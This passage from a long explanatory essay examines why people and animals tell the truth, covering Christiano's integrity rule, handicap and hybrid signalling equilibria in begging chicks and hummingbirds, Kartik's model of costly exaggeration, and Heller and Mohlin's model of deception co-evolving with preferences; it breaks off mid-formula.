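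The third reason is that people are especially suspicious of anyone who cheats when exposure is unlikely. That suspicion may be justified if such lies separate honest from dishonest people more sharply. A critic replied under the post that observers seldom know what risk a liar thought he was taking, and often assume that people who break rules don't expect to be caught. A lie with an even chance of exposure can also look worse, because it suggests recklessness as well as dishonesty. The tenfold figure is best read as an upper estimate for a careful observer who knows the odds.

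If a lie has no chance of being discovered, it makes no difference how strongly others would react to it. Christiano accepts that this case is special but thinks it hardly ever arises, because it requires that nobody can see the act, notice signs of it beforehand, or know anything about how the person reasons. As soon as one of these conditions fails, he expects the consequences of bad behaviour to become much worse.

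Another critic argued that an ideal utilitarian, who always acts to produce the most good overall, would count the effect of each lie on people's trust. The critic added that in practice people trust those who follow ordinary norms rather than Christiano's. Christiano answered that an ideal utilitarian should want to stop being one, and cited Derek Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver finds a man stranded in the desert and will take him to town only if the man will pay on arrival, which the driver is good at judging. Once in town, the man would gain by keeping his money, so a man who always does what is best from then on would not pay, and the driver would refuse him the ride.

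In *Taking integrity literally*, the blogger Benjamin Hoffman raised a different difficulty for Christiano's rule, using the example of hiding Anne Frank's family from the Nazis. A person who asks how the neighbours would react if they knew gives them influence they do not deserve over the decision. Christiano replied that the act would show the neighbours only that he would resist if he disagreed so deeply with the regime. Hoffman answered that such regimes punish exactly that independence. Christiano's rule therefore needs a way to exclude hostile opinion, but does not supply one.

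About six years after writing the post, Christiano said he still broadly endorsed it, though with less conviction. He had come to think his attempts to derive all such norms from consequences involved some motivated reasoning. He was also more reluctant to retaliate against people who wronged him. But he had become more sympathetic to the idea that one's own choice is evidence of what similar agents elsewhere will choose, which strengthens the part of the argument that many readers find hardest to accept.

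### 3. Make honesty a policy

Someone who doubts both replies can still compare policies instead of individual lies. Deciding case by case whether to lie depends on estimating the chance of discovery, which people sometimes get wrong. With 5 to gain and 49 of future trust to lose, a speaker who puts the risk at 5 percent tells the lie. If the true risk is 20 percent, the expected loss is 9.8, which is more than the gain. Overestimating the risk doesn't make up for this, because the speaker then stays honest and gives up at most 5. People are also more likely to tell a lie when they have underestimated its risk.

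The risk of discovery may also grow after the lie, because electronic records last for years and better methods of detecting lies might one day expose old ones. Discovery may also hurt people other than the liar. For example, a campaigner who lies for a cause can discredit everyone else who works for it.

Overconfidence is a particular danger for people who lie with good intentions. A campaigner who thinks the public is too biased to accept a very beneficial policy may misstate the evidence. But the public may have a good reason to object, and the campaigner is less likely to discover it if people are responding to a false account. Admitting failures can also earn trust. The charity evaluator GiveWell publishes a page about its mistakes, including a 2007 scandal over disguised self-promotion online. This works better for an organisation that already has a fairly good reputation, since a long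 list of failings from an unknown one might just put people off.

Four circumstances make the policy more attractive:

- People deal with each other repeatedly.
- They have good ways of assessing whether someone is truthful.
- Their society values truthfulness highly.
- The person wants to improve the world, and not merely to obtain money or sex.

It is less obvious that reformers have a stronger incentive to be honest. Changing the world usually means persuading many people, so credibility is worth more to a reformer than to someone pursuing private gain. But a charity fundraiser who never meets the same donor twice has only a weak incentive to be honest, despite having a noble aim, and political movements have spread many false claims without obvious harm to themselves.

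Lying is also very common, and even some plants deceive. This counts against the claim that honesty pays better for everyone, but it does not show that lying pays better, because liars earn exactly as much as honest people in a mixed equilibrium. A trader passing through a town, for example, meets none of the first three conditions, so the argument for a policy of honesty gives him little reason to adopt it.

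### 4. Value honesty for its own sake

People often care how someone made a decision as well as what they decided. In 2015 Moshe Hoffman, Erez Yoeli and Martin Nowak published a model of why we trust people who cooperate without first working out how much they would lose by it. In each round, one player can look at how tempting it is to defect before choosing whether to cooperate. The other player sees whether the first player looked and what she did, and decides whether to continue the relationship.

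Suppose that honesty earns a speaker 1 per round and the relationship has a 90 percent chance of continuing after each round, so staying honest is worth an expected 10 in total. Lying ends the relationship. In each round, a lie has a 90 percent chance of being worth 3 and a 10 percent chance of being worth 30. A speaker who looks at what a lie would gain before deciding will lie when she sees the 30, because it exceeds 10. A speaker who decides without looking expects only 5.7 from lying (0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 30), so she does better to be honest.

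Now suppose that the listener gains 1 from an honest statement and loses 20 from a lie. A speaker who looks to see whether lying would benefit her more than honesty is honest nine times in ten, but the listener still loses an average of 1.1 per round. The listener therefore does better to walk away from any speaker who looks, even one who has been honest so far. This makes it best for the speaker to be honest without looking, and the relationship continues.

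The same reasoning applies to a person who stops to work out whether a lie would be discovered, but only if the listener can see them doing it. A speaker who could check in secret would keep the listener's trust and still take the 30 when it came up.

Experiments suggest that observers notice whether people calculate before deciding. Jillian Jordan and colleagues (2016) found that people were more likely to help without checking the cost when others could see how they decided. Those who didn't check won more trust and proved more trustworthy. In the same year, Valerio Capraro and Jotte Kuilder reported that observers took looking at the payoffs as a sign of selfishness, although in their data those who looked were no more selfish. If their result is typical, people benefit from seeming uncalculating, whether or not this reflects their character.

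*Consequentialists (in society) should self-modify to have side constraints* (2022), a forum post, describes two equally skilled surgeons who both refuse to kill a patient to give the organs to others. Andrew refuses because he finds murder unthinkable, and Bob because he thinks the risk of discovery is too high. Most people would choose Andrew, because Bob might kill a patient if he misjudged the risk or correctly saw that there was none. Bob would win more patients if he came to find murder unthinkable too. For the same reason, people are more likely to trust somebody who hates lying than somebody who wants to avoid a reputation for it.

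The post also applies this to Christiano's rule. Others may worry that a person who has integrity only for its consequences will one day find an argument for an exception. Valuing integrity for itself removes that worry, but the person will then sometimes tell the truth when a lie would have done more good. The post therefore recommends this change only where the extra trust outweighs the lost opportunities, and does not settle how far to take it.

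Readers asked why Bob shouldn't just pretend. The answer was that people discuss their moral views and can read each other well enough to get at least weak evidence. Weak evidence may not be enough to distinguish Andrew from a Bob who has good reasons to sound like him. One reader suggested anger at other people's lies as a hard-to-fake sign, but another thought a surgeon worried about consequences could be just as outraged.

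It is also not clear that Bob can change. Deciding that a value would be useful does not make him hold it, much as deciding that belief in God would be prudent does not make someone believe. The post suggests that he stop overriding the moral intuitions he already has, which seems realistic for people brought up to dislike lying. Hoffman similarly argues that people who practise informing others accurately become better at it and worse at manipulation, so in a mostly friendly environment they should not train themselves to think of lies first.

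A person who values honesty has a reason to tell the truth even when a lie would not be discovered, because being honest is itself something they want. This explains the honesty of people who already care about it, but does not give Hobbes's Foole a reason to start caring.

### The case for lying more often

In all four replies, lying is something to resist. The opposite view is that a statement is an action like any other, and that people should lie whenever the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, including lost credibility, angry victims and the risk of prison. On this view, complete honesty doesn't guarantee that a person will be believed, because honest people are often wrong. Listeners want reliable statements, and a well-informed person can tell some lies and still be more reliable than most.

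A reputation for honesty also varies by subject. Someone who lies about being well, or about liking a friend's hat, won't necessarily lose credibility as a witness or an accountant. These lies also carry almost no risk, because nobody can check a private feeling.

A job applicant may be so fond of the company's product that a frank answer about it would strike the interviewer as odd. If he plays his enthusiasm down, the interviewer may form a more accurate opinion of how well he would do the job. In Sobel's terms, his answer would be a lie that does not deceive. He could perhaps find a truthful answer that worked as well, but he might not think of it in time. Yudkowsky follows a strict code of literal truth, but in *Meta-Honesty* he concedes that such a code suits people who are quick with words, and he has never urged it on others. He also doubts that honesty makes anyone better at spotting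 lies, since con artists are probably better at spotting them than many honest people are.

This reasoning is hard to extend from small courtesies to a general rule. Nobody can really calculate the consequences of each lie, and even a supporter of the approach has to make up the numbers. The people most tempted to use it also have a stake in the answer. The approach is sensibly paired with advice to check what others say instead of relying on their good character, but checking takes effort that trust would save.

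Christiano's test separates the two kinds of case fairly well. A guest who would praise any dinner can tell the host so without losing a friend, though the host will then learn little from the praise. A seller who would hide any defect that buyers could not trace to him has to conceal that policy from every buyer, and may have to lie whenever one asks about it.

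## When false signals are costly and when they are cheap

The lies considered so far took no effort or resources to tell, and the liar suffered only if somebody noticed. Some false signals use up energy or time even when nobody notices the lie. A weak animal would spend energy growing large ornaments, and a manager would spend time falsifying accounts. Biologists have argued for half a century about whether the resources that false signals require explain honesty.

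### The handicap principle

In 1975 the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed that animal signals are honest because they are wasteful. A long tail makes it harder for a peacock to escape predators, and a weak male could not survive with one. Quanta Magazine's *Hunger Game* compares such a male to a poor man who does not buy a Maserati. A peahen can therefore trust a long tail as a sign of strength. Biologists widely accepted this "handicap principle" after Alan Grafen published a mathematical model of it in 1990.

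The simplest illustration is John Maynard Smith's Sir Philip Sidney game (1991), named after the Elizabethan poet who, according to legend, gave his water to another soldier while lying wounded on a battlefield. Rich and Zollman's chicks begged day after day, but in the original game a chick can beg only once. *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories* (Kane and Zollman, 2015) sets out the payoffs. Food is worth *a* to a needy chick and *b* to a healthy one, where *a* is larger than *b*. The parent loses *d* by giving the food away, and the chick loses *c* by begging. Because parent and chick are related, each also counts the other's gains and losses at a fraction *k* of their value.

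The parent wants to feed only needy chicks if ka > d > kb. A needy chick gains a − kd from being fed and a healthy one gains b − kd. Honest begging is therefore an equilibrium if

a − kd ≥ c ≥ b − kd.

Suppose that food is worth a = 8 to a needy chick and b = 4 to a healthy one, that the parent loses d = 3 by giving it, and that parent and chick each count the other's gains and losses at k = 1/2. The parent then gains 1 by feeding a needy chick and loses 1 by feeding a healthy one. A needy chick gains 6.5 from being fed, and a healthy one gains 2.5. If begging takes the same amount from either kind of chick, and that amount is between 2.5 and 6.5, only needy chicks gain by begging, so chicks beg honestly.

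Honest begging can leave both parent and chicks worse off than no begging. If begging costs a chick 2.5, the parent gains 1 by feeding a needy chick but counts half of the chick's cost as its own loss, so it ends up 0.25 worse off than if chicks never begged and it never fed them. If 60 percent of chicks were needy, the parent could feed every chick without waiting for a signal. It would then gain 0.2 on average instead of losing 0.15, and chicks would gain 4.9 instead of 2.4. Carl Bergstrom and colleagues raised this problem in 1997, and it makes the origin of such signals hard to explain.

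The costs are also hard to find in nature, as with begging in young birds. Számadó, Zachar and colleagues argue in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* that an honest signal can have any cost at equilibrium, even a negative one. Even the peacock's tail may not be the burden that Zahavi supposed, since they cite evidence that males with longer trains take off faster. But strong males may both grow longer trains and fly better, so finding out what a long train costs a weak male would require lengthening his train experimentally.

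### The cost of lies that nobody tells

Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001) showed in *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language* that honesty depends on what a false signal would cost, so the honest signals that animals send can cost nothing.

In the simplest example, an animal of quality q can send a signal of any strength s. Signals up to s = q do the animal no harm, and any stronger signal kills it. Every animal wants others to think it is of high quality, so each signals its true quality. Receivers can believe every signal, and no animal is harmed by sending one.

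The cost of a false signal can deter lying without being fatal, as long as it exceeds the benefit. In the begging example, suppose that begging costs a needy chick nothing and a healthy chick 3. A healthy chick would lose 3 to gain 2.5, so it stays silent. Only needy chicks beg, so somebody who measured the cost of begging in this population would find none, and might wrongly conclude that cost played no part in keeping begging honest.

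When quality varies continuously, honesty depends on how steeply the cost of a signal rises near the animal's true quality, because a slight exaggeration must cost at least as much as it gains. If the cost stays low up to the true quality and then climbs sharply, honest signals cost little. If it climbs smoothly from the start, every animal bears a cost even when it signals honestly.

In Grafen's model, the cost of a display rises smoothly with its strength. A male of quality q who displays with strength s keeps a fraction q^s of his chance of survival, so a display of strength 1 leaves a male of quality 0.8 with 80 percent of that chance and a male of quality 0.2 with 20 percent. Lachmann and colleagues analyse a version in which quality ranges from 0.2 to 0.8. At the honest equilibrium, a male of quality 0.8 gives up about 12 percent of his chance of survival and a male of quality 0.5 about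 16 percent. When they replaced q^s with a cost that rises sharply near the honest display, the loss fell to about 1 percent or less, so Grafen's conclusion that honest signals must be costly came from his choice of formula.

In *Honest signalling made simple*, Chisausky, Bergstrom and colleagues therefore separate the handicap *hypothesis* from the handicap *principle*. The hypothesis, which may well be true of some species, is that costly signals can be honest because they cost dishonest animals more. The principle that honest signals between animals with conflicting interests must be costly is false.

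A false signal is not always costlier to give than a true one. A predator that hears a begging chick is equally dangerous whether or not the chick is hungry. Other animals can make lying costly by punishing liars. Male sparrows have black bibs whose size indicates how well they fight. The feathers cost almost nothing to grow, but other sparrows attack a bird whose bib exaggerates his strength. Paper wasps also punish false facial markings. A rival can test a sparrow by starting a fight, whereas a peahen cannot test a male's genes before she mates with him. Lachmann and colleagues therefore expect signals to be cheap where interests agree or receivers can verify the claim, and costly elsewhere.

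They apply the same idea to human language, in which a false sentence is as easy to say as a true one. A dealer who sells a car that does 20 miles per gallon can expect trouble if he said it did 30, but probably not if he said 10. The penalty applies only to claims above the true mileage, which are the lies that would benefit him.

Punishment also suits language because listeners can punish a false sentence as a whole. Suppose a language has three words for food ("goat", "rabbit" and "apple") and three for numbers. If honesty depended on the cost of each word, "two" would have to be costly enough to stop somebody who needs one goat from asking for two. It would then be too costly for anyone who needs two apples. A listener who punishes false requests avoids this problem.

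Mistakes make punishment less efficient. If sparrows sometimes misread each other's bibs, honest birds get into fights too, and a sharp penalty becomes a gradual one. Lachmann and colleagues also leave open why anyone would punish. If verification takes effort, nobody has a reason to test signals that are always true, which is the same difficulty as in the inspection game.

### Signals that are sometimes false

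Suppose now that begging has a low cost for all chicks and nobody punishes false begging. If the cost is 1 and parents always respond, a healthy chick gains 2.5 by begging, so honest begging cannot last. But if every chick begged, parents would ignore them. Kevin Zollman, Carl Bergstrom and Simon Huttegger showed in 2013 that many signalling games of this kind have an equilibrium between these extremes. They call it a hybrid equilibrium because the signal is sometimes false and receivers sometimes ignore it, but it still carries information.

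Let m be the share of high types, meaning those whom the receiver would like to reward. Here they are the needy chicks. High types always signal, and low types signal falsely with probability α. The chance that a signaller is a high type is then m/(m + α(1 − m)). Receivers respond only if they are confident enough, and they are indifferent when this chance equals some threshold t. Solving for α gives

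α = m(1 − t)/(t(1 − m)).

Low types must also be indifferent between signaling and not signaling. So if a signal costs them c and a response is worth v to them, receivers respond with probability c/v.

In the example, the parent gains 1 by feeding a needy chick and loses 1 by feeding a healthy one, so t is 0.5. If 30 percent of chicks are needy, α is 0.15/0.35, which means about 43 percent of healthy chicks beg. These make up 30 percent of all chicks, the same share as the needy ones, so half of all begging is false. If begging costs 1, parents feed 1/2.5, or 40 percent, of the chicks that beg, so 12 percent of all chicks are healthy ones that beg and are fed.

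Three assumptions are necessary. The signal must cost low types something, but less than a response is worth to them. It must cost high types a smaller fraction of what a response is worth to them, so that they still want to signal when receivers respond only some of the time. And m must be below t, since otherwise receivers would respond to everybody even without a signal.

The table shows what happens when the costs change.

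| Cost of begging | Cost of feeding | Healthy chicks that beg | Begging chicks that get food |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 43% | 20% |
| 1 | 3 | 43% | 40% |
| 2 | 3 | 43% | 80% |
| 3 | 3 | 0% | 100% |
| 1 | 3.5 | 14% | 44% |

The receiver's payoffs determine how often low types lie, through t, and the low type's payoffs determine how often receivers respond. Doubling the cost of begging from 1 to 2 therefore doubles the number of liars who succeed but leaves the rate of false begging unchanged. A heavier penalty has a similar effect in the inspection game. Raising the parent's cost of giving food increases t from 0.5 to 0.75 and cuts false begging by two thirds.

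Unlike a penalty in the inspection game, the cost of a signal can eliminate lying altogether. Once begging costs more than 2.5, no healthy chick gains by it, even if parents believe every request. A liar bears this cost whether or not anybody checks, so lying would not return if listeners stopped checking.

In a hybrid equilibrium, signals carry information, but the receiver would do just as well to ignore them. Begging raises the chance that a chick is needy from 30 to 50 percent, but at 50 percent the parent gains no more by feeding the chick than by ignoring it. Only needy chicks benefit, because for the others the cost of begging cancels out what they gain from it on average.

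### Do populations reach this state?

An equilibrium may exist without any population reaching it. Kane and Zollman tested this with simulations in which behaviours that earned more than average became more common. They ran 1,000 random sets of payoffs, each from 1,000 different starting mixes of behaviour. When signals were costly enough for full honesty, hardly any starting mix led to it in almost half of the payoff sets, and the population usually ended up without meaningful signals. Honest signalling evolved most often when the signal cost little more than the minimum needed for full honesty. With cheaper signals, populations reached the hybrid equilibrium much more often, except when signals were nearly free.

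Kane and Zollman then gave chicks a choice between a high-cost signal and a low-cost one. In the vast majority of games, the hybrid equilibrium, which uses only the low-cost signal, was the more likely outcome. This is good evidence against honesty that depends on high-cost signals. But in their game, a given signal costs needy and healthy chicks the same, which excludes the cost-free honest signals that Lachmann and colleagues described. The simulations therefore do not show that partial honesty would outcompete those signals. The payoffs were also drawn uniformly at random and may be very different from those of real animals.

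In Kane and Zollman's model, populations near the hybrid equilibrium can circle it forever instead of settling down, much as crime and inspection rates do in large populations.

Chisausky, Zollman and Ruxton (2025), in *Exploring the importance of stochasticity to hybrid equilibria*, added chance by simulating individual animals. Evolution still drew populations towards the hybrid equilibrium, but they swung around it irregularly, and often drastically. The size of the swings depended on the frequency and size of mutations, and faster evolution on one side could reduce the swings on the other. Signalling also did not start easily in populations that had none. A biologist who visited such a population once could find almost any rate of false signals. Chisausky and colleagues suggest that the swings could help identify a hybrid equilibrium, though this would take observations over many generations.

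Számadó (2017), in *When honesty and cheating pay off*, notes that some earlier simulations of bluffing in animal fights produced lasting mixtures of honest animals and cheats, while others did not.

Experiments offer some support. *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* describes a laboratory study by Rubin and colleagues in which people with conflicting interests developed partly informative signals. *Why not lie* reports an experiment with pairs of blue jays. Birds with a common interest signalled honestly whatever the cost, but those with conflicting interests often deceived when signals were cheap and did so far less when signals were expensive. The hybrid model predicts this drop in deception if the higher cost exceeds what a deceiver can gain. A stricter test would use several costs below that gain, because the model predicts the same rate of deception at all of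 them.

### Hummingbirds that look like males

The white-necked jacobin, a hummingbird, may be a natural example. All young jacobins have bright blue and white plumage, which males keep as adults, while most females become duller. About 20 percent of adult females stay bright, although *Female hummingbirds with male-like coloration may avoid aggressive interaction at food resources*, an earlier conference abstract, gives about 30 percent. Earlier fieldwork by Jay Falk and colleagues suggested that other hummingbirds harass bright females less.

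In 2025 Falk, Zollman, Bergstrom and Alejandro Rico-Guevara modelled male-like appearance in female birds as a hybrid equilibrium. Males are the high types and always look male, some females copy them, and other birds decide whether to attack. Zollman explains in a University of Washington account that if all females looked male, other birds would stop believing the signal.

If half of adults are male and a fifth of females are bright, five in six bright adults are male, so the model requires t to be roughly 83 percent. If 30 percent of females are bright, t should be about 77 percent. Biologists could compare these figures with what a bird gains by chasing off a female and risks by attacking a male, though the many bright juveniles would complicate the comparison. Bright plumage must also have some disadvantage for females, or they would all keep it for as long as it sometimes worked.

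The model relies on behavioural data that the team already had, and Falk has yet to test the model's broader predictions in the wild, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Cloaked in Color*. A model's fit to the data used to build it is weaker evidence than a successful prediction.

Bright plumage in females might also be a by-product of selection on males. Diamant, Falk and Rubenstein (2021), in *Male-like female morphs in hummingbirds*, asked whether this was so or whether selection had favoured the plumage in females themselves. They examined specimens from more than 300 species and found that bright females had evolved independently in different parts of the family. Even if avoiding harassment explains why some females are bright, it does not explain why the figure is 20 percent rather than 5 or 50. *Male‐Like Plumage in an Urban Nesting Veraguan Mango*, about another hummingbird,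 describes the causes of this frequency as still unclear.

Begging is no easier to interpret. Hugh Drummond, who studies blue-footed boobies, told Quanta Magazine that parents may ignore a begging chick for up to 20 minutes and then suddenly feed it. This could be the unreliable response that the hybrid model predicts, or the parents could be waiting for the food to digest.

### When everyone exaggerates

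A chick can only beg or stay silent, but people can usually choose how large a lie to tell. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) studies senders who want the receiver to think somewhat too highly of them but face a cost for lying. That cost may come from audits, the work of falsifying evidence or a dislike of lying. It is lowest for the truth and rises increasingly fast as the lie gets larger.

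In Kartik's equilibria, almost everyone exaggerates and receivers allow for it. This may explain Sobel's referees, who all overstate their candidates by one grade without misleading anyone.

Suppose referees rate candidates from 0 to 100, and each wants the reader's estimate to be 5 points above the truth. A referee's loss is the square of the distance between the estimate and that target, plus the square of the exaggeration. If everyone were honest and readers believed them, each referee would lose 25. But a referee who added 2.5 points would lose only 12.5 (2.5² + 2.5²), so others would do the same. Once readers subtracted 2.5 points, the best exaggeration would rise to 3.75, and it would keep rising as readers adjusted, until it settled at 5 points.

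A candidate who deserves 60 then gets a rating of 65, which readers correctly interpret as 60. The referee gains nothing by lying and loses 50, of which 25 is the cost of lying. But a referee who truthfully wrote 60 would lose 100, because readers would take it to mean 55, 10 points below the referee's target. A referee who commits to honesty therefore hurts the candidate, because readers treat an honest referee like all the others.

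In one equilibrium of this example, referees give every candidate above about 93 a rating of 100, the top of the scale, so readers can't tell these candidates apart. Referees exaggerate less about the very weakest candidates. Kartik finds more generally that receivers can work out the quality of low types exactly, while high types share the highest claims. Almost every statement is a lie in Sobel's sense, but readers remain uncertain only about the best candidates.

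Lowering the cost of lying increases the waste. If exaggeration cost half as much, referees would add 10 points instead of 5, and the total cost of lying would rise from 25 to 50 per reference. Candidates above about 88 would all get 100. Claims approach the truth when lying is very costly, but become extremely inflated and convey little information as the cost nears zero. Kartik suggests stockbrokers' analysts as a real example, because they tend to overrate companies that their firms do business with, but their careers also depend on accuracy.

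Every referee exaggerates in this model because a small lie does the referee almost no harm. A referee loses 1 for the first point of exaggeration, while being thought one point better is worth 9. If referees instead lost 10 for every point, as they might if an employer complained about even slight overstatement, no exaggeration would be worthwhile. Referees would all tell the truth, readers would believe them, and nobody would incur the loss.

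## Why pretending to have other preferences is harder than having them

A chick that begs falsely uses up energy, and a referee who exaggerates risks an audit. The burden of pretending to have other preferences is mostly mental effort. Someone who cares only about money but wants partners to think he cares about fairness has to work out what a fair person would do, then do it whenever they might notice. A fair person doesn't have to work this out, because she can just do what she wants.

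If this effort outweighs the gains from pretending, mimics would earn less than honest people and so would not spread. That would solve the problem they pose for Frank's account of conscience.

### The steps of the argument

1. A pretender has to work out what the preferences he displays would recommend, and also what would serve the ones he really has.
2. He has to do this again in every new situation, because no list of rehearsed answers covers them all.
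3. He sometimes slips, and a slip tells other people a lot about him.
4. Someone who really has the displayed preferences earns the same trust with less work.

Suppose a client of the joint venture pays the same bill twice. An honest partner tells the client. A pretender has to work out what a fair person would do, how much he would gain by keeping quiet, and whether his partner would find out. If he keeps quiet, he must remember to seem surprised when the client notices. Liars face similar demands within a single conversation. *Advancing Lie Detection by Inducing Cognitive Load on Liars*, a review of theories of deception, mentions the effort of making a message plausible, appearing honest and monitoring the listener's reactions.

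A pretender needs to do extra thinking only when fairness and self-interest might conflict, so he doesn't do twice as much thinking as an honest person. In most situations the fair choice is also in his interest, and he can do what everyone else does, though he has to notice when the two might conflict. He also avoids some of the work that honest people do, since it can be hard to decide what is fair, and he only needs to do what looks fair.

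Suppose honest people slip, or do something out of character, in 0.5 percent of new situations, and pretenders in 5 percent. One slip then multiplies the odds that somebody is a pretender by ten. In a population that is 90 percent honest, it lowers the chance that the person is honest from 90 to 47 percent. A pretender has a 36 percent chance of getting through 20 new situations without a slip, and an 8 percent chance of getting through 50. He would have to cut his slip rate to 1.4 percent to have an even chance of getting through 50, which takes more skill or care.

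### Letting the ability to deceive evolve

Economists often use the "indirect evolutionary approach", which Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari pioneered in 1992, to study how preferences spread. People in these models do whatever best satisfies their own preferences, but their material payoffs determine which preferences become more common. Frank's account of conscience has the same structure.

Most of these models, like Frank's, assume that people can see each other's preferences at least sometimes. In *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, Heller and Mohlin (2019) instead let the ability to hide preferences evolve together with the preferences.

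Each person in their model has a type (u, n). The utility function u describes what the person wants, and the cognitive level n is a positive whole number. Reaching level n costs k(n), which is zero for level 1 and rises without limit. The cost could be the energy a larger brain uses, or the time someone spends learning to manipulate people instead of learning a trade.

People meet in random pairs. Someone at level n deceives a partner at a lower level n′ with probability q(n, n′), and nobody can deceive a partner at the same level or a higher one. A successful deceiver sees the victim's preferences and can make the victim believe anything about what the deceiver will do. The victim then does what seems best given that belief. If neither deceives the other, both see each other's preferences and play a Nash equilibrium of the game those preferences define.

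### When honesty survives

Two numbers determine whether an honest population is stable. The *deviation gain*, g, is the most that a person can gain by departing alone from what everyone else does. In the original joint venture it is 2, because a cheat earns 6 from an honest partner and an honest person earns 4. The *effective cost of deception* is

c = min k(n)/q(n, 1), taken over all levels n from 2 upwards.

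It is the lowest ratio, across levels, of the cost of the ability to deceive to the chance that the deception works against someone at level 1.

Heller and Mohlin prove that a population in which everyone behaves the same way can be stable if and only if that behaviour is efficient and g is at most c. Efficient behaviour gives a pair the highest possible total payoff, which in the joint venture means that both are honest. The proof also requires a "punishment action", which keeps any partner's payoff below the efficient level. In the joint venture this is cheating, since nobody can earn more than 2 when their partner cheats. In other settings, it can be refusing to contribute to a shared project or starting a price war.

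Suppose only levels 2 and 3 are easy enough to matter. The last column of the table shows what a pretender earns in a population of honest people, who earn 4 each.

| Pretender's level | Cost | Chance of success | Cost divided by chance | Pretender's earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 3.9 |
| Level 3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 4.1 |
| Level 3, if it costs more | 1.1 | 0.5 | 2.2 | 3.9 |

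With the costs in the first two rows, c is 1.8. This is below 2, so pretenders at level 3 can invade. If level 3 costs 1.1 instead, c rises to 2.2 and they can't invade.

To see why honesty is stable when g is less than c, imagine that all residents are at level 1. Each is content to be honest with a partner who is sure to be honest, but prefers to cheat if there is any chance that the partner will cheat. Newcomers at level 1 cannot hide what they are. If they ever cheat residents, residents cheat them back, and they earn at most 2. Among themselves they average at most 4, because no pair can do better. Newcomers at a higher level earn at most 6 when they deceive a resident and at most 4 when they don't, so after paying for their ability they expect no more than

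4 + 2q − k.

This exceeds 4 only if k/q is less than 2. Since c is the lowest value of k/q, no level of ability is worthwhile when c is above 2.

If c is below 2, some level has a k/q below 2. Newcomers at that level can cheat whenever they deceive a resident and be honest the rest of the time. They earn 4 + 2q − k, which is more than 4 because k is less than 2q, so they spread.

The residents are all at level 1 because everybody in a uniform population earns the same from the game. More sophistication would use up part of a player's earnings, so anyone who had it would gain by giving it up. Inefficient behaviour cannot last because newcomers could earn more than the residents. If everyone cheats and earns 2, newcomers could cheat the residents, recognise each other, and be honest among themselves. They would earn 2 from residents and 4 from each other.

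Heller and Mohlin's formal statement includes the case where g equals c, but in the joint venture honesty fails in that case too. If level 3 cost exactly 1, a pretender would earn 4 from an honest partner after costs, just as an honest person does. Two pretenders who were honest with each other would each earn 3, while an honest person who met a pretender would average 2. Pretenders would therefore do slightly better as soon as there were any.

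The gain from cheating did not affect the share of people who cheat in either the inspection game or Frank's model, but here it can determine whether honesty survives.

### If deception is cheap

When c is below 2, the joint venture has no stable state in this model, because pretenders can invade an honest population and newcomers who recognise each other can invade a dishonest one. Heller and Mohlin conjecture that the population would cycle endlessly between periods when almost everyone is naive and honest and periods when people of different cognitive levels coexist and behave inefficiently. They leave the analysis of these cycles to later work.

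Honest people may be able to protect themselves by becoming harder to fool. Heller and Mohlin show this in an extension where people's preferences can depend on whom they are dealing with. Suppose everyone is at level 2, is honest with others of the same type, and cheats everyone else. A pretender at level 3 has a cost only 0.4 higher than the residents', but has to deceive people who are nearly as clever. If the deception succeeds 15 percent of the time, the effective cost is 0.4/0.15, or about 2.7, and honesty is stable even though level 3 costs only 0.9. Everyone earns 3.5 instead of 4, because being harder to fool costs each person 0.5.

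The same extension can produce a steady share of pretenders in a different game. Two people who share a resource get 1 each. Someone who grabs it from a sharer gets 1.6 and leaves the sharer with 0.7, and two grabbers get nothing. People share with their own type and grab from others, but those at level 2 can always convince those at level 1 that they are of the same type. Suppose being at level 2 reduces a person's payoff by 0.5 and being at level 3 reduces it by 1. If x is the share of people at level 2, those at level 1 earn 1 − 0.3x, and those at level 2 earn 1 + 0.6(1 − x) − 0.5. These are equal when x is one third. If pretenders become more common than that, they meet too few victims to make up for the 0.5 they lose.

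This mixture is stable only because a deceiver gains more (0.6) than the victim loses (0.3). In the joint venture, a cheat gains 2 and the victim loses 4, so pretending becomes more attractive as pretenders spread. A pretender is safe from other pretenders because people at the same level can't deceive each other. If most lies hurt their victims more than they help the liar, this model gives little reason to expect a steady share of pretenders.

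It does show how much effort people can waste on outwitting each other. Suppose people play rock-paper-scissors and the winner takes 1 from the loser. People at level 2 always beat those at level 1, but reaching level 2 costs 1. A population with 90 percent at level 2 can be stable, and everyone in it loses 0.9 per game on average. If nobody had reached level 2, they would all break even.

### What people have to see

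Heller and Mohlin's deceivers are unrealistically powerful because their victims never consider that a convincing story might come from a deceiver. Heller and Mohlin justify this by saying that each deceiver tells a different story, so nobody hears the same one often enough to learn what usually follows it. They conjecture that a population stable against such strong deception would also be stable against a weaker kind.

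The model also favours honest people by assuming that both partners see each other's preferences perfectly whenever deception fails. Heller and Mohlin also examined the case where each person sees the partner's type only with some probability below 1 and otherwise learns nothing. In that case, honesty is never stable in games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, however costly deception is.

The residents in the proof help to explain why, because they tolerate no risk of cheating. If they accepted partners who cheated one time in ten, a newcomer could openly cheat at that rate and average 4.2. But when residents with no tolerance can't see whom they are dealing with, even a few cheats in the population make them prefer to cheat every unknown partner, since any of them might be one.

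This is a serious limitation, because the experiments on judging honesty found that people judge each other's character with limited accuracy. A high cost of pretending can stop pretenders from abusing people's ability to recognise honesty, but it can't replace that ability where it's missing. Real people may be better placed than the model's residents, since they often know something about a partner's past conduct even when they can't judge the partner's character.

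The model also assumes that good deceivers are equally good at detecting deception. Heller and Mohlin defend this as an approximation, arguing that both abilities depend on understanding other minds. Their main result changes little if less sophisticated people occasionally deceive more sophisticated ones.

### Why many situations matter

Heller and Mohlin study a single game, so they can't test the claim that pretending takes effort again in every new situation. They mention that people face many games in reality, and that this might explain why cognitive abilities differ. Other work models selection across games. *Smart Transformations* (2015), for example, looks for general ways of turning payoffs into preferences that do well on average over a class of games.

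DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, ask when it is cheaper to have preferences about other people than to follow fixed habits. In their main example, two people each choose how much effort to make. If person i chooses a and person j chooses b, person i earns

a(κb + m − a),

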